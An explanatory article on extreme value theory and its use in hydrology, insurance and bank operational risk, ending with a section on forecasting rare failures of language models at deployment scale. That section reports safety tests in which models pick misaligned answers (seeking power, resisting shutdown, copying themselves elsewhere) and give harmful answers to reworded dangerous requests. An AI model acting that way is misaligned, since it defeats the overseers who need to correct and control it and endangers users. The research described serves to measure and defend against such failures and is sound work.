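# Extreme value theory and its use for modelling rare catastrophic AI harms

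## What extreme value theory proves about maxima and tails

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that describes the largest (or smallest) values in a sample. It is mainly used to estimate the probability of an event bigger than any on record. Hydrologists apply it to floods, insurers to large claims and banks to market losses. The theory dates from the 1920s, but *Bridging Heavy Tails and Artificial Intelligence* (de Carvalho and Richards, 2026) notes that nearly a century passed before it had much connection with AI. In AI safety, it can be used to forecast how often models will fail once very many people use them, and to model how severe AI accidents could become.

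*An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values* (Coles, 2001) describes a typical problem in which an engineer must design a sea wall to last 100 years, using ten years of local sea-level readings. The wall has to withstand a level that probably isn't in the data.

Suppose the hourly readings are independent draws from one distribution, and write F(x) for the probability that a single reading is at most x. The largest of n readings, Mₙ, is at most x only if every reading is, so

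P(Mₙ ≤ x) = F(x)ⁿ.

The engineer could estimate F from the data and raise it to the power n, but tiny errors in F become large ones in the result. If the sea has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing some level in any given hour, the chance that it never does so in the 8,760 hours of a year is 42%. If the hourly chance is 2 in 10,000, that chance falls to 17%. Extreme value theory offers a way to avoid this problem, because for large n the distribution of the maximum has nearly the same form for a very wide range of F.

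### The limit theorem for maxima

As n grows, Mₙ on its own just creeps towards the top of the range of possible values, which is not informative. So one subtracts a constant bₙ and divides by a constant aₙ > 0, choosing both to keep the result stable. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem concerns what can then happen. Suppose that for some choice of constants

P((Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ ≤ x) → H(x) as n → ∞,

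where H is non-degenerate, meaning that it does not put all its probability on a single point. Then H is a Gumbel, a Fréchet or a Weibull distribution, up to a shift and a stretch. The central limit theorem plays a similar role for averages, with the normal distribution as the limit. The "suppose" matters, though: the theorem restricts what a limit can look like and does not guarantee that there is one.

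Fisher and Tippett (1928), in *Limiting Forms of the Frequency Distribution of the Largest or Smallest Member of a Sample*, stated the result without a rigorous proof. Gnedenko proved it in 1943 and gave the exact conditions on F that lead to each type.

Only three types are possible because the limiting distribution H must be max-stable, meaning that H^k equals H, up to a shift and a stretch, for every k. The three families are the only distributions with this property. H must have it because, if we split nk draws into k blocks of n, the largest of all the draws is also the largest of the k block maxima. For large n, the overall maximum therefore has approximately the distribution H after one rescaling and approximately H^k after another, so H and H^k can differ only by a shift and a stretch.

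Two cases are easy to work out by hand. Both use the fact that (1 − c/n)ⁿ tends to e^(−c).

Take exponential draws first, with P(X > x) = e^(−x). Set aₙ = 1 and bₙ = log n (the natural logarithm). Then

P(Mₙ − log n ≤ x) = (1 − e^(−x − log n))ⁿ = (1 − e^(−x)/n)ⁿ → exp(−e^(−x)),

which is the Gumbel law. The maximum grows like log n, with a random wobble around it whose size does not change.

Now take Pareto draws with P(X > x) = x^(−2) for x ≥ 1. Set aₙ = √n and bₙ = 0. For x > 0,

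P(Mₙ/√n ≤ x) = (1 − x^(−2)/n)ⁿ → exp(−x^(−2)),

which is a Fréchet law. Here the maximum grows like the square root of n, and the wobble grows with it. Going from a hundred draws to a million raises log n from 4.6 to 13.8, but it raises √n from 10 to 1,000.

Uniform draws between 0 and 1 lead to the Weibull type. As the number of draws n grows, their maximum approaches 1, and the gap shrinks like 1/n.

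Von Mises put the three types into a single formula in 1936. It attracted little notice until the meteorologist A. F. Jenkinson derived it again in the 1950s, apparently unaware of the precedent. This is the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution:

H(x) = exp( −(1 + ξ(x − µ)/ψ)^(−1/ξ) ),

for all x that make 1 + ξ(x − µ)/ψ positive. The location µ shifts the distribution, the scale ψ > 0 stretches it, and the shape parameter ξ determines the type. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−e^(−(x − µ)/ψ)), the Gumbel law. The exponential draws above have ξ = 0, the Pareto draws ξ = 1/2 and the uniform draws ξ = −1. Nobody knows aₙ and bₙ for real data, but as Coles points out this does no harm, since µ and ψ absorb them.

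### What the shape parameter means

If ξ is negative, the limiting distribution has an upper bound at µ − ψ/ξ. River floods can appear bounded in this way. Smith and Weissman, in *Extreme Values*, rework Jenkinson's analysis of 92 years of annual maximum floods at Hartford, Connecticut, and estimate ξ = −0.26. This implies an upper bound of 33.2 feet, about three feet above the highest flood in the record.

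If ξ is zero, the tail is roughly exponential. The values need not have an upper limit, but very large ones quickly become rare. Annual maximum sea levels at Port Pirie in South Australia are close to this case. Coles estimates ξ at −0.05 from data for 1923 to 1987, with a standard error of about 0.1, so the data are consistent with a ξ of zero.

If ξ is positive, the tail follows a power law. The chance of exceeding x falls off like x^(−1/ξ), where 1/ξ is called the tail index. With a tail index of 2, doubling the level cuts the chance of exceeding it to a quarter, however high the level already is. With a low tail index, the few largest events make up much of the total. Large insurance claims often behave this way. Smith and Weissman describe 393 claims by a multinational oil company over 15 years, in which the largest claim accounted for 26% of the total and the ten largest for 55%.

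When ξ is positive, the mean and variance can be infinite. The mean of a positive quantity equals the area under the curve P(X > x). If that curve falls like x^(−1/ξ), the area is finite only if 1/ξ > 1, so the mean is finite only if ξ < 1. The variance depends in the same way on the area under x · P(X > x), and is finite only if ξ < 1/2. The Pareto distribution used for the draws above has ξ = 1/2, with a mean of 2 and an infinite variance. When the mean is infinite, the average of a growing sample never settles, because occasional new records are large enough to pull it up. Smith and Weissman note that statisticians consider ξ > 1 unrealistic in most applications, but not all.

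### Exceedances over a high threshold

Using only annual maxima discards information, since the second-largest flood of a bad year may be higher than the largest of a quiet one. A second theorem covers every observation above a high threshold u. Each such observation is called an exceedance, and the amount by which it exceeds u is called its excess.

De Haan and Balkema (1974), in *Residual life time at great age*, approached the matter through lifetimes: given that a light bulb has already burned for t hours, how much longer will it last? Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, was after the probability of extremely large future observations. The result, the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, is that as u rises towards the top of the range, the distribution of the excess approaches the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD):

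P(excess ≤ y) ≈ 1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

or 1 − e^(−y/σ) when ξ = 0. The scale σ depends on u. This approximation holds exactly when suitably rescaled maxima have a limit, and the ξ is the same in both theorems.

The shared ξ follows in two steps. If F(x)ⁿ is close to the GEV distribution, then taking logarithms gives

n · P(X > x) ≈ (1 + ξ(x − µ)/ψ)^(−1/ξ)

for large x, because −log F is nearly 1 − F when F is near 1. The chance that an exceedance of u also exceeds u + y is the ratio of this expression at u + y to its value at u. The factor n cancels, and the ratio simplifies to (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ) with σ = ψ + ξ(u − µ). The exponent has not changed. Both theorems describe the same tail, once through its highest point and once through everything above a line.

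In the two worked examples the approximation is exact. For exponential draws, the excess over any threshold is again exponential with mean 1, so a draw that passes 10 will exceed it by only 1 on average. For the Pareto draws, P(X > u + y given X > u) = (1 + y/u)^(−2), which is a GPD with ξ = 1/2 and σ = u/2, so the mean excess is u. If losses follow this distribution, those above 10 million average 20 million, and those above 100 million average 200 million.

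The GPD describes only the size of the exceedances, so a full model also needs their rate. Modellers usually assume that the number of exceedances per year follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent rare events. If the excesses follow a GPD, the largest value of the year then has exactly a GEV distribution. The rate and the sizes can change separately, so exceedances might become more common without becoming larger.

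### What the theorems leave open

Neither theorem gives the value of ξ, which has to be estimated from data and strongly affects how large extreme excesses are. The table shows the excess that a given fraction of exceedances will surpass under four GPDs with the same scale, σ = 1, but different values of ξ.

| ξ | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
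| 0 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 61 | 1,998 |
| 1 | 9 | 999 | 999,999 |

Most values in a sample of a few dozen exceedances fall in the range of the first column, where the four distributions are within a factor of five of one another. The other two columns require extrapolation. Coles concedes that this takes a "leap of faith" and that no data can check it. The defence is that some problems demand extrapolation anyway, and that a rule with a mathematical rationale is better than one without. This seems right, but it only supports using the GEV and GPD families and doesn't show that any particular estimate from them can be trusted. Coles also warns that the usual error bars are lower bounds on the uncertainty, since they assume that the model is correct.

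Convergence can also be very slow. Maxima of normal draws tend to the Gumbel law, but the error shrinks only like 1/log n, so halving it requires squaring the number of draws. For any realistic n, a GEV distribution with a slightly negative ξ fits better than the Gumbel law. Smith and Weissman's formula puts this ξ at about −0.10 for a thousand draws, −0.04 for a million and −0.03 for a billion. A negative ξ implies an upper limit, but the normal distribution has none, so a negative estimate of ξ does not prove that a physical limit exists. Lognormal quantities, whose logarithms are normal, can lead to the opposite mistake. Their maxima also tend to the Gumbel law, but for finite n they have a heavier tail. If the logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, the maximum of a million draws looks like one from a power-law tail with ξ around 0.17.

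For some distributions, the maxima have no extreme value limit, however they are rescaled. Pickands wrote that the required condition holds for all common continuous distributions, but it fails for some distributions of counts, such as the Poisson. As k grows, the Poisson probability of reaching k + 1 shrinks towards zero relative to the probability of reaching k. The maximum of a very long sample therefore nearly always falls on one of two neighbouring integers, and no rescaling turns that into a smooth curve. Geometric counts fail for a similar reason. Other distributions have tails too heavy for the theory. If P(X > x) = 1/log x, for example, 7% of draws exceed a million and almost 4% exceed a trillion.

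The basic theorems also assume independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Real extremes tend to come in clusters, as hot days do. Provided that the dependence between distant parts of the series dies away, the GEV distribution remains the only possible limit, and clustering enters through one extra number, the extremal index θ, which lies between 0 and 1:

P(Mₙ ≤ u) ≈ F(u)^(nθ).

In ordinary cases, θ is one divided by the average cluster size. If hot days come in runs of four, the hottest day of the summer is distributed like the hottest of a quarter as many independent days. This correction fails when one influence persists through the whole series, because the dependence never dies away. Smith and Weissman also construct a case in which a slowly moving background process drives the observations and θ falls to zero, so the formula no longer describes how the maximum grows.

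Extreme value models are harder to apply when conditions change over time. A "1,000-year" sea level is meaningful only if conditions stay the same, and Coles prefers to speak of a level that has a low probability in a given year under current conditions. Statisticians can let µ, ψ or ξ depend on some measured quantity, but the result then depends on which quantity they choose. On June 30, 2021 the temperature in Kelowna, British Columbia, reached 44.6°C, more than 5°C above the next-highest annual maximum since 1984. Smith and Weissman fitted GEV distributions to the earlier years. When they let µ follow the global mean temperature, the estimated upper limit for 2021 was 41.6°C. When they used the regional mean temperature instead, it was 44.5°C, still slightly too low. A Bayesian version of the second model, which averages over the uncertainty in the parameters, gave about an 11% probability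 that ξ was above zero, meaning there was no upper limit. Given the regional temperature in 2021, it gave a 0.35% chance of the annual maximum reaching 44.6°C, or roughly once in 300 years.

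## Estimating a tail from data, and how this has fared in hydrology, insurance and finance

The limit theorems narrow the choice of curve to two families, each fitted by a different method. The block maxima method divides the record into equal blocks, usually years, and fits a GEV distribution to the highest value in each. The peaks over threshold method fits a GPD to the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold. Peaks over threshold uses more of the data but requires an arbitrary cutoff, as the Society of Actuaries' *Modeling Extreme Events* notes. Hydrologists have traditionally used annual maxima, which are all that some old river records contain. Insurers and banks have lists of individual losses, which suit peaks over threshold better.

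### Flood levels from annual maxima

Flood engineers usually want a return level. The 100-year level is the one that the water has a 1% chance of exceeding in any given year, so the chance of at least one such flood in a century is 63%. Given a fitted GEV distribution, the T-year level is

z = µ + (ψ/ξ) · [(−log(1 − 1/T))^(−ξ) − 1].

For the sea levels at Port Pirie, Coles estimated ξ at −0.05, µ at 3.87 metres and ψ at 0.20 metres. With these values, the formula gives a 100-year level of 4.69 metres. Coles's 95% interval runs from about 4.5 to 5.3 metres. It extends further above the estimate than below it because 65 years of data constrain the true level much more tightly from below than from above.

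That interval holds only if the sea keeps behaving as it did from 1923 to 1987. If the mean sea level rose by 20 centimetres and nothing else changed, µ would rise by the same amount. The chance of passing 4.69 metres in a given year would then increase from 1% to 3.4%, so the old 100-year flood would occur about once every 30 years.

The Hartford record of 92 annual maxima implied that the Connecticut River could not rise above 33.2 feet there. But the record does not include March 1936, when heavy rain on melting snow brought the river to 37.6 feet, or September 1938, when a hurricane brought it to about 35 feet. The 92 maxima were not enough to establish an upper limit. Engineers later built flood-control dams on the river's tributaries, so the 1936 and 1938 levels do not show how high the same rain would raise the river today. To estimate the current 100-year level, an analyst has to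 adjust the old flood levels for the dams or leave them out, and the choice affects the estimate of the shape parameter ξ.

### Peaks over threshold, step by step

The method treats exceedances as independent, so the analyst first has to group those that belong to the same event. If a river stays above the threshold for four days, the four daily exceedances belong to one flood. A common rule is to treat exceedances less than, say, three days apart as one event and keep only the highest value from each event. Insurance losses may already be grouped this way, if each figure is the total for one fire or one storm.

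The next step is to choose the threshold u. The theory requires u to be high but does not specify how high. *Estimating the Tails of Loss Severity Distributions Using Extreme Value Theory* (McNeil, 1997) describes the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. If u is too low, the GPD is a poor approximation and the estimates are biased, but raising u leaves fewer exceedances, which makes the estimates vary more from sample to sample.

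One way to choose a threshold is the mean excess plot, which shows the average excess over each candidate threshold. If the data follow a GPD with ξ below 1, the plot is a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ), so the analyst looks for the level above which it straightens out. A rising line means a power-law tail, a flat one an exponential tail and a falling one a bounded tail. The plot fails when ξ is 1 or more (Chen and Wang, 2024, *Infinite-mean models in risk management*), because the true mean excess is then infinite, although the average of any sample is finite.

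The second plot shows the estimate of ξ at many different thresholds. Raising the threshold of a GPD changes its scale but not its ξ, so the estimates should level off once the threshold u is high enough. Some analysts skip the plots and take the top 5% of observations. Cirillo and Taleb think this rule works well enough for losses (*Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, 2016).

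The analyst then estimates ξ and σ by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the observed excesses most probable. For N excesses y₁, …, y_N, a computer searches for the ξ and σ that maximise

−N log σ − (1 + 1/ξ) · Σ log(1 + ξyᵢ/σ).

If ξ is above −1/2 and the number of exceedances N is large, the estimate of ξ is approximately normally distributed with standard error (1 + ξ)/√N. Halving the standard error therefore requires four times as many exceedances.

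The fitted GPD covers only losses above u. To get the chance that any loss exceeds x, one multiplies by the share of all n losses that exceed u:

P(X > x) ≈ (N/n) · (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Analysts usually use logistic regression to let the share N/n vary with, say, a patient's age and health. The Society of Actuaries article warns that ordinary logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events.

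Setting the expression equal to 1 − p and solving for x gives the quantile q, which a loss has a probability p of staying below:

q = u + (σ/ξ) · [(n(1 − p)/N)^(−ξ) − 1].

Banks call this value-at-risk. It gives no indication of how far losses go once they pass q, so risk managers also use the expected shortfall, which is the average of the losses above q. These losses exceed q by amounts that again follow a GPD, with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(q − u). The mean of a GPD is its scale divided by 1 − ξ, so for ξ below 1

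expected shortfall = q + (σ + ξ(q − u))/(1 − ξ).

The last step is to report a 95% interval for the high quantile q. A good method is to fix q at each of a range of trial values, find the best-fitting parameters given that value, and keep every q for which the log-likelihood comes within 1.92 of its maximum. Adding and subtracting two standard errors works badly, because the error in a high quantile can be much larger upwards than downwards. Reporting only a single best estimate also tends to understate the chance of extreme events, because it leaves out the possibility that ξ is larger.

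### A worked example

Suppose an insurer has records of 1,000 losses, 50 of them above u = 10 million, and estimates σ at 5 million. For the 99.9% quantile, n(1 − p)/N is 1,000 × 0.001/50 = 0.02. If ξ = 0.5, then 0.02^(−0.5) = 7.07, and q = 10 + 10 × 6.07 = 70.7 million. The expected shortfall is 70.7 + (5 + 0.5 × 60.7)/0.5 = 141 million. The table gives the results for other values of ξ, in millions.

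| ξ | Median excess over u | 99.9% quantile | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.7 | 40 | 53 |
| 0.5 | 4.1 | 71 | 141 |
| 0.8 | 4.6 | 147 | 718 |
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 255 | infinite |

The typical excess is nearly the same in every row, so only the few largest losses can show which row is right. With 50 exceedances, an estimate of ξ = 0.5 has a standard error of 0.21 and a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.92. If σ stays at 5 million, the expected shortfall is about 40 million at the lower end of that interval and more than 2 billion at the upper end. If the true ξ were 0.8, a test at the 5% level would reject ξ = 0.5 only about a third of the time. The insurer would need about 220 exceedances to reject it four times out of five, which would take about 4,400 losses in total at the same threshold.

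### Danish fire insurance losses

*Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (2025) explains that tail estimates matter most to reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, because handling extremes is one of their main responsibilities. McNeil gives the example of a reinsurer that wants to cover the part of each Danish fire loss between 50 and 200 million kroner. The data are 2,156 losses of over a million kroner each, from 1980 to 1990, adjusted to 1985 prices. Only six fell between 50 and 200 million, and the largest loss in the data was 263 million.

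A plot of the losses over time showed no sign of clustering. The mean excess plot rose in a fairly straight line, and became straighter above 10 million and perhaps again above 20 million. McNeil then fitted GPDs above several thresholds. The amounts in the table are in millions of kroner, and the quantiles are for losses of over one million kroner.

| Threshold | Exceedances | ξ (standard error) | 99.9% quantile | 99.99% quantile |
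|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 532 | 0.67 (0.07) | 129 | 603 |
| 4 | 362 | 0.72 (0.09) | 147 | 770 |
| 5 | 254 | 0.63 (0.10) | 122 | 524 |
| 10 | 109 | 0.50 (0.14) | 95 | 306 |
| 20 | 36 | 0.68 (0.28) | 103 | 477 |

The estimates are similar where there are data. For the 99.5% quantile, which about ten of the recorded losses should exceed, they range from 38 to 46 million, but for the 99.99% quantile, which probably none of the losses exceeds, the highest estimate is 2.5 times the lowest. The reinsurer's expected payout per loss is 0.24 million kroner with a threshold of 4 million and 0.13 million with a threshold of 10 million, so the lower threshold nearly doubles the price. McNeil suggests that a cautious company might use the lower threshold even though the fit is slightly worse. Competition favours the higher threshold, because a lower premium is easier to sell.

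A single loss can also change the estimates substantially. When McNeil removed the largest loss, the estimate of ξ from losses above 10 million fell from 0.50 to 0.39, and the 99.9% quantile fell from 95 to 77 million. Adding an invented loss of 350 million instead raised them to 0.60 and 118 million. McNeil therefore advises analysts to check the largest figures carefully and to be wary of discarding any as outliers. In *Discussion of the Danish Data on Large Fire Insurance Losses*, Resnick showed that several other statistical techniques support McNeil's conclusions.

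### Operational risk at banks

Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed internal processes, people or systems, or from external events. Examples include fraud, lawsuits and computer failures. A single loss can be enormous, as when fraudulent trading cost Société Générale about $6 billion. Under the international rules known as Basel II, banks could use their own models to decide how much capital to hold against such losses, but the capital had to cover a year's losses in all but one year in a thousand.

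No bank has a thousand years of data, so the Basel Committee, which sets these rules, collected losses from many banks. Moscadelli (2004), in *The Modelling of Operational Risk*, analysed more than 47,000 losses from 89 banks, divided into eight business lines, and found that peaks over threshold described the tails well. But the estimate of ξ was above 1, which implies an infinite mean, in six of the eight lines, and the highest estimate was 1.39.

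The pooled data were still sparse in the tail. Asset management, for example, had 1,109 losses, of which 107 exceeded the threshold. Its estimated ξ was 0.85, and the formula above gives a standard error of about 0.18, so the 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 1.2. It is also unclear how many of the six high estimates differ significantly from 1, since Cirillo and Taleb count three and Chen and Wang count two.

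Other data have given similar results, though. *Heavy-tailed distributional model for operational losses* (Giacometti, Rachev and colleagues, 2007) reports tail indices below 1, equivalent to ξ above 1. Chen and Wang list examples outside banking, including tail indices of 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents and for cyber losses, and about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta.

Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006), in *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk*, warned that when losses have an infinite mean, a single loss can be large enough to ruin a bank, and diversification stops helping. For independent losses with the same power-law tail, a very high quantile of the sum of two is about 2^ξ times the quantile of one. Two risks held separately need twice the capital of one, so combining them reduces the capital needed when ξ = 0.5 (a factor of 1.4) but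 increases it when ξ = 1.2 (a factor of 2.3). The heaviest tail also dominates when a bank adds up losses across its business lines, so one line with an infinite mean gives the whole bank an infinite mean.

The capital figures also depend on losses far outside the data. Cirillo and Taleb use Moscadelli's estimate that a large international bank has about 60 losses of over €1 million a year. If the bank's worst loss of the year exceeds some level only one year in a thousand, then about 1 in 60,000 of these losses exceeds that level. Raising ξ from 1.0 to 1.2 with σ unchanged makes the level more than seven times as high, and about a hundred exceedances are too few to distinguish those two values of ξ.

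Cirillo and Taleb object that a bank cannot lose more than it is worth, so the true mean must be finite. They stretch the scale of losses so that this upper limit moves to infinity, fit a GPD to the stretched values, and convert the results back. For corporate finance, with a limit of 100 billion, this barely changes the 99% quantile of about €9.7 million but reduces the expected shortfall from infinity to €191 million. Halving the limit lowers it further, to €166 million. The objection is correct, but much of the new figure comes from the range between the largest recorded loss and the limit, where the estimate depends entirely on the fitted curve. The limit also applies only to the bank's own losses, and Cirillo and Taleb leave aside any that spread through the financial system.

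It is also doubtful that extreme operational losses are independent. Zied Gara and Lotfi Belkacem of the University of Sousse argue that these losses occur in groups rather than at random, according to *Cluster model relies on op risk 'storms'*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net.

In March 2016 the Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed to abolish the internal models. It cited their complexity and the wide range of modelling practices, which made capital figures more variable, hard to compare and less credible. It did not single out extreme value theory. The Basel Committee (2017) adopted the change the following year, and the new standard took effect in January 2023.

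The replacement is a formula set out in the Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*. A bank multiplies an indicator based on its income and expenses by rates of 12% to 18%, which gives €5.37 billion for an indicator of €35 billion. Larger banks then adjust the result for their average losses over the previous ten years, unless the national supervisor has switched this adjustment off. *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach* (Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope, 2016) tested the version proposed in 2016 and found that it did not respond properly when a bank's risks changed. US regulators issued new proposals in March 2026 (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). *Foreign banks can swerve US Basel op risk capital charges* (Clancy, 2026) reported that these proposals would let some banks opt out of the operational-risk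 charges altogether.

Risk.net's *Extreme value theory has hidden risks, research finds* reports a study by Ralf Kellner of the University of Regensburg and co-authors, which found that extreme value theory may involve more model risk than traditional methods do. Model risk is the risk of error from a wrong or badly fitted model. In the Danish fire loss data, for example, the choice of threshold alone changed the estimated 99.99% quantile by a factor of 2.5.

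Defenders reply that the uncertainty exists whichever method is used, and that other methods hide it. McNeil's results support them. A lognormal distribution fitted to all the Danish losses puts the 99.99% quantile at 239 million kroner, while an ordinary Pareto distribution puts it at 1,453 million, six times as much. A company that fits only one of these curves can't see how much its estimate depends on that choice. Even a GPD can make the estimate look more certain than it is if the analyst fits it to all the losses. The standard error of ξ is then only 0.04, compared with 0.14 above the 10 million threshold, but most of the extra precision comes from small losses, which are weak evidence about large ones.

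This is a good defence when the analyst can report a range. The Basel rules required a single capital figure for each bank, so a bank had to choose one threshold and one estimate of ξ, and another bank with similar losses could reasonably choose different ones.

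## Forecasting how often AI models will fail at deployment scale

Before releasing a language model, a developer usually tests it on hundreds or thousands of queries, but the released model may receive billions a day. If one query in ten million makes the model give dangerous instructions, a test set of 10,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of missing the problem, while a billion real queries will include about a hundred such failures.

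One remedy is to test on far more queries that are also more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replays past user conversations with a new model and counts how often it misbehaves. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, OpenAI tried this on about 1.3 million conversations and, for GPT-5.4, finalised its predictions before looking at any data from real use. But Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that direct counting becomes imprecise when a behaviour is rare enough. If a behaviour never appears in a million conversations, its true rate could still be 3 in a million (the upper end of a 95% interval), which would mean 3,000 cases in a billion conversations.

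### Extrapolating from near failures

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use extreme value theory to forecast failures that have not yet appeared in testing. Their method relies on the randomness of a language model's answers, which means that a model may refuse the same request 9,999 times and comply once. The probability that one fixed query produces a specified unwanted behaviour is its elicitation probability, p. An ordinary test records only whether each query led to a failure, so it does not distinguish between a thousand queries that all passed. Their elicitation probabilities may nevertheless range from 10^−12 to 10^−3, and the highest ones show how close the model came to failing. Forecasters can use these values as they use the high water levels in a river record.

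For each test query, the forecaster estimates p and converts it into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p and can take any value. The method assumes that for high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ follows a straight line:

log P(score > ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a < 0.

This is the Gumbel case (ξ = 0). The forecaster fits the line to the ten highest scores by least squares, extends it to the score that only one query in n would exceed, and converts that score back into a probability. Because the line is straight, −log p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

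Suppose that the worst query in 100 produces the behaviour with probability p = 10^−6, and the worst in 1,000 with p = 10^−4. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. It should shrink by another third, to 2.67, for the worst query in 10,000, and by a third again, to 1.78, for the worst in 100,000. The forecast is therefore that some query among 100,000 will have p = 10^−1.78, or about 0.017, and produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts, although no test query did so more than once in 10,000. The result depends heavily on the measured values. If p for the worst query in 1,000 had been half an order of magnitude lower or higher, the forecast would have been 0.003 or 0.064.

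The same line gives the share of queries whose p exceeds a chosen level. In this example, p exceeds 0.5 for about one query in 2.4 billion. A third forecast is the chance that at least one of n queries leads to the behaviour if the model answers each query once. This chance can be high even if every p is tiny. For example, a million queries with p = 10^−6 have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

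The argument for a straight line is partly an analogy with training. When developers train models with more computing power, the logarithm of the average error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power. Jones and colleagues reason that drawing more queries and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar law. This makes ξ = 0 a sensible first guess, but ten scores are too few to check it, because an estimate of ξ from ten exceedances has a standard error of about 0.3. The straight line also implies that p for the worst query approaches 1 as n grows, so the forecast would eventually be too high if a safeguard kept p below 1% for every possible query.

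### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries. Measuring very small probabilities by sampling answers would have taken too much computation, so most tests used the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, or a keyword in it, which takes a single pass through the model to calculate. For two Claude models and their base versions, the researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual highest.

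A second group of tests used 107 multiple-choice questions in which one of the two answers was misaligned, meaning that the model would seek power, resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The researchers used Claude to write 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model for a particular use. They then forecast how likely the worst prompt was to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose the misaligned answer.

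The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a lognormal distribution to −log p for all the queries, including the ordinary ones.

| Forecast | Line through top ten | Lognormal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentence: p for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful keyword: share of queries with p above a set level | 0.8 | 3.7 |
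| Harmful sentence: chance of at least one occurrence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned answer: p for the worst system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned answer: share of system prompts with p above 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.1 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the lognormal fit. Low forecasts are more dangerous because they can falsely reassure a developer. The average error fell from 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000. The lognormal fit barely improved, probably because most of the added queries were ordinary.

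The errors for misaligned answers are much smaller, but these probabilities were often large, and a forecast cannot be off by many orders of magnitude when the true value is near 1. When no test prompt had a p above 0.5, the average error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the lognormal fit. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it does when it can respond freely.

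The longest of these extrapolations covered about three orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from a thousand queries to a billion would cover six, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far. Jones and colleagues expect it to extend "seamlessly" to larger deployments, but their experiments can't show this. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt their queries to the model.

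### Measuring small probabilities directly

The probability of one exact sentence is a poor substitute for the probability of a harmful answer, because a model can give the same information in many ways. Jones and colleagues ran a smaller test in which they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those containing a keyword. The forecasts did well, with an average error of 0.17. However, repeated sampling takes a lot of computation when p is small.

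In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They alter the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers. They then sample from this version and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it, compared with the unsafe version. An answer that is 1,000 times as likely in the unsafe version counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 10^−4, for which ordinary counting would need 10 to 20 times as many samples. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) used a related method to estimate probabilities down to about 10^−5, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three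 of direct measurements.

Small probabilities of a harmful answer are common. Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, which its developer had trained to refuse harmful requests, on 313 such requests. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of them, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. Innocent-looking changes of wording could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so measuring it for one version of a request reveals little about the others.

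Angell and colleagues then tried to predict the worst case among new queries. They took 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, for a total of 7,725 queries, and used a random 30% to predict the other 70%. To predict the worst of n new queries, they raised the observed cumulative distribution of p to the power n, a method that does not require extreme value theory.

The predictions matched the held-out queries well. Angell and colleagues state that they do not rely on the limit theorems, and without a fitted tail, their calculation gives a zero chance that any new query will exceed the highest p in the evaluation set. This hardly mattered because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set. If the researchers split the data by individual rewording, as their description suggests, nearly every "unseen" query had another version in the evaluation set. The experiment is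 good evidence that importance sampling gives usable values of p, but it does not test extrapolation. Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates in Jones and colleagues' method, in place of the probability of a fixed sentence.

### Kinds of failure missing from the test set

Better estimates of p would not help if the test queries were the wrong ones. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyse the errors of the straight-line method and show that, apart from a remainder that is small for many tails,

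forecast score − actual highest score ≈ noise + curvature − missing kinds.

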